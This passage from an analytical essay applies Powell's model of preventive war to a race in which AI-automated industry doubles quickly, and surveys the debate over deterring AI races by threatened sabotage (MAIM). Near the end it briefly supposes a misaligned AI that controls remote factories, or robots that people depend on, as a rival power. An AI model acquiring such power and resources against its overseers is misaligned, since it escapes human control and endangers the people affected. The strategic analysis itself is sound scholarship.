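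In his model, a rising state A and a declining state B divide something of value in every period. A would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ from the next period on. War costs B an amount c_B, and δ is the weight B gives to the next period compared with the present one. B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Suppose A is the challenger, its chance of winning will rise from 0.1 to 0.7, δ is 0.9, and B would lose as much from fighting as two periods of owning everything are worth. The left side is then 0.53 and the right side 0.02, so B attacks. Owning everything forever is worth 10. If B attacks, it expects 90% of that minus its losses from fighting, or 7. If it waits, it gets at most 1 in the first period, and after that A can demand nine-tenths of the total, which leaves B with at most 1.9 overall.

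The condition is very easy to meet. With the same costs, a rise from 0.1 to 0.15 would be enough, because B pays for the war once and enjoys its winnings for ever. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects to one-off costs in a related model by Fearon, since they become negligible when states care a lot about the future. In Powell's own version, war permanently destroys a share of whatever there is to divide. His general condition for war is

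δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what the rising and the declining side could each secure by fighting at time *t*, and B is now the value of everything they have to divide. The left side measures how much the rising side's position improves in one period. The right side is what the two would save by not fighting. If the improvement exceeds the saving, the rising side cannot credibly offer enough to keep the declining side from attacking.

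For a preventive war between states that give the future nearly full weight, the condition becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the challenger's chance of winning from one period to the next and *d* is the share that war would destroy. (In the rest of this discussion of Powell's model, *d* is not a doubling time.)

| Share that war would destroy | Rise in the challenger's chance of winning needed for war |
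|---|---|
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 33% | 50 points |
| 50% or more | no rise is large enough |

Applying this to a doubling-time race requires an assumption about how industry affects the chance of winning. Suppose a side's chance equals its share of the two bases combined. A challenger a tenth of the incumbent's size then has a 9% chance. If the challenger doubles every year and the incumbent every 20 years, the challenger's chance rises by seven points in the first year and by at most 16 in any later year. If war would destroy 20% of everything and the incumbent could attack once a year, the incumbent would always do better to accept what the challenger offered, even though it would end up much the weaker side. If the challenger instead doubled every month, its chance would rise from 9% to almost 100% within a year, and the incumbent would attack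 unless war would destroy nearly half of everything.

The length of a period matters as much as the doubling time. A period in the model is the time between one opportunity to attack and the next, so it is longer for an incumbent that is slow to prepare. With yearly doubling, the challenger's chance of winning can rise by up to 32 percentage points in two years, which exceeds the 25 needed for war. A government that could strike at short notice might therefore feel safe waiting, while a slower one might attack early because it did not expect another opportunity.

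The result also depends on how sharply an advantage in size decides a war. In the Lanchester models, a challenger's chance of winning jumps from 0 to 100% almost instantly as it crosses its threshold. The incumbent would then attack just before the challenger reached the threshold, unless the war would destroy half of everything. Luck makes the change more gradual in real wars, but nobody knows how gradual.

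Powell shows that the same inequality covers the advantage of striking first, if Δ is the difference between a side's chance of winning when it attacks first and its chance when its enemy does. He also notes that, even without a shift in power, a state may have a motive to attack because arming forever to deter a rival can cost more than one attempt to eliminate it. This motive would be strong against a rival whose industry kept doubling, since the incumbent's defence budget would have to keep up. An incumbent might also try to capture the rival's industrial base. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

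The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon, more cautious about 1914, suggests that the preventive motive made war more likely in combination with other causes, such as misjudging what a rival would do. Germany's leaders accepted a serious risk of war because they feared Russia's growing strength, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

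He also says a rising state can avert an attack by limiting its new strength or handing some of it over, as European powers did when they let rivals gain territory to match their own conquests. A challenger could build some of its factories in the incumbent's territory and under the incumbent's control, or accept a cap on its size. The incumbent would have to believe that the cap would last. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests that an AI built to refuse to help one country overpower another could make such a promise more believable, though other states would need a way to check how it had been built.

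### When the incumbent cannot be sure

These models assume that both sides see the power shift coming. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), treat a military build-up as a choice by the rising state. If the declining state could see the build-up clearly and would attack to stop it, the rising state would not begin, and there would be no war. When the signs are unreliable, the rising state may gamble on building unnoticed, and the declining state may attack on suspicion alone. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

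A state might attack on weak evidence. Suppose the incumbent would lose half of everything it has if the build-up were completed, and a tenth if it went to war. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the build-up is real exceeds 20%, so up to four in five attacks could be mistakes.

Automated industry fits Debs and Monteiro's argument less well than a weapons programme does. Factories and power plants pay for themselves in peacetime, so a country has good reasons to build them even if it might be attacked. The incumbent would be more likely to misread the build-up's purpose than to miss it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images far more easily than they can tell what software it runs. They could probably see steelworks and solar fields too, but a base built to enrich a country's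 citizens would look the same for years as one built to overtake a rival, especially if a challenger planning for war put off making weapons.

The incumbent loses little by waiting for better evidence if its rival's base grows slowly. In six months, a base that doubles every year grows by 41%, while one that doubles every month becomes 64 times as large.

### The proposal to deter a race by sabotage

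In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that states could turn this temptation to strike into a source of stability. They expect powerful states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence. If every state knew this, none could hope to gain lasting dominance by racing ahead. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the attacks as escalating from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

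Much of the criticism concerns whether the threat is believable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the leading projects depend on a few kinds of vulnerable equipment. They argue that the projects' data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

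Other critics doubt that anyone would know when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observes that such deterrence schemes assume AI progress has a stage that outsiders can detect and interrupt before it is too late. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal admits. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the clearest line to draw is at AI research done entirely by AI, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals, for example, have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The critic David Abecassis thinks fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give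 months to years.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. The threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up its AI project, because it would lose about as much by giving up the project as it would in the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection and have a reason to choose less dangerous methods.

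War could also start by accident. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, ready to attack over ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race to superintelligence, and argue that agreed inspections and a known series of escalating responses would make the standoff less dangerous than unplanned attacks would. That is a fair answer as long as the milder responses are available. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

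### Would it cover factories as well as data centres?

The proposal is about AI projects and would cover an industrial build-up only indirectly. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at AI research run by AI, and building more factories does not cross it. A challenger could stop improving its AI and keep doubling its industry with the systems it already had.

Some of the targets are the same, though. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists strikes on the energy supplies for AI training among the threatened attacks, and factories may draw on the same power stations. A strike on data centres would destroy little of an automated economy's capital, but the factories they direct could stand idle until replacements arrived. A base that doubles every year would need a year or more to replace all its computing at the usual rate of chip production, if it could keep its chip plants running.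 If it imported its chips, replacement could take much longer.

Speed is less of a problem for factories, since industry that doubles in a year gives far more warning than software that might improve in weeks. The objection from Rehman and colleagues is also weaker. A challenger could keep its existing factories by agreeing to stop growing and might lose them if it refused, so the threat gives it a real reason to comply. But deciding where to draw the line is harder, because no single factory would make the challenger dangerous. There would also be many more sites to hit than the hundreds that already concern Mazarr.

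Mazarr would replace the threat of attack with better intelligence, protection against the harm AI could do, and promises not to attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment that would let one country dominate. Powell's condition supports part of this, because a gradual change gives the declining side less reason to fight at any given moment. The same reasoning is less reassuring for an incumbent in a doubling-time race, which could decide correctly every year that war was not worth it and still be overtaken.

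*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI industries better able to survive an attack. Resilience would make an incumbent less afraid of being disarmed and so give it less reason to strike first. It would also protect the challenger. If better protection meant that a strike destroyed 50% of the challenger's industry instead of 90%, the strike would set the challenger back one doubling instead of 3.3. The incumbent might then decide not to attack, or it might attack before the protection was finished.

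### Reasons to hold back

A challenger that only builds factories gives the incumbent no obvious cause for war. Forethought notes that a country could outgrow the others without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. The incumbent would have to attack first, based on a forecast, and persuade its own citizens and allies that the forecast was right.

By striking, the incumbent would also lose a profitable trading partner. If imported robots let the incumbent double every ten years instead of every 20, its economy would be 41% larger after five years instead of 19%. A challenger that started at a tenth of the incumbent's size and doubled every year would catch up after 3.7 years instead of 3.5. Trade would therefore make the incumbent's citizens visibly richer but barely delay the challenger's overtaking them. Companies that sold to the challenger would probably oppose a war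 while the profits lasted.

Politicians may care less about the distant future than Powell's simplified condition assumes. In the earlier case with two years between chances to attack, the incumbent fights if it gives the next period nearly as much weight as the present one, but not if it gives it only four-fifths as much. A leader who expects to leave office before the challenger catches up would suffer the war's damage and see little of the benefit.

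The threat of retaliation is a stronger deterrent than any of these. If the challenger could respond with nuclear weapons, the war might well destroy more than half of what the two sides were competing for, in which case no shift in power would justify an attack in Powell's model. A small state with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally willing to protect it could not rely on this threat. A misaligned AI with a few remote factories could not either, unless it had found another way to do comparable harm.

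Some challengers would be difficult to attack because their machines were part of the incumbent's own economy. A foreign company might run robot factories in the incumbent's territory, or a misaligned AI might control robots that people had come to depend on. A strike that destroyed 90% of the challenger's base and 20% of the incumbent's would still set the challenger back by three doublings relative to the incumbent, compared with 3.3 if the incumbent lost nothing. This would help the incumbent in the race, but its government would have to destroy a fifth of its own industry, including plants that supplied its population and armed forces, to prevent something that had not yet happened.
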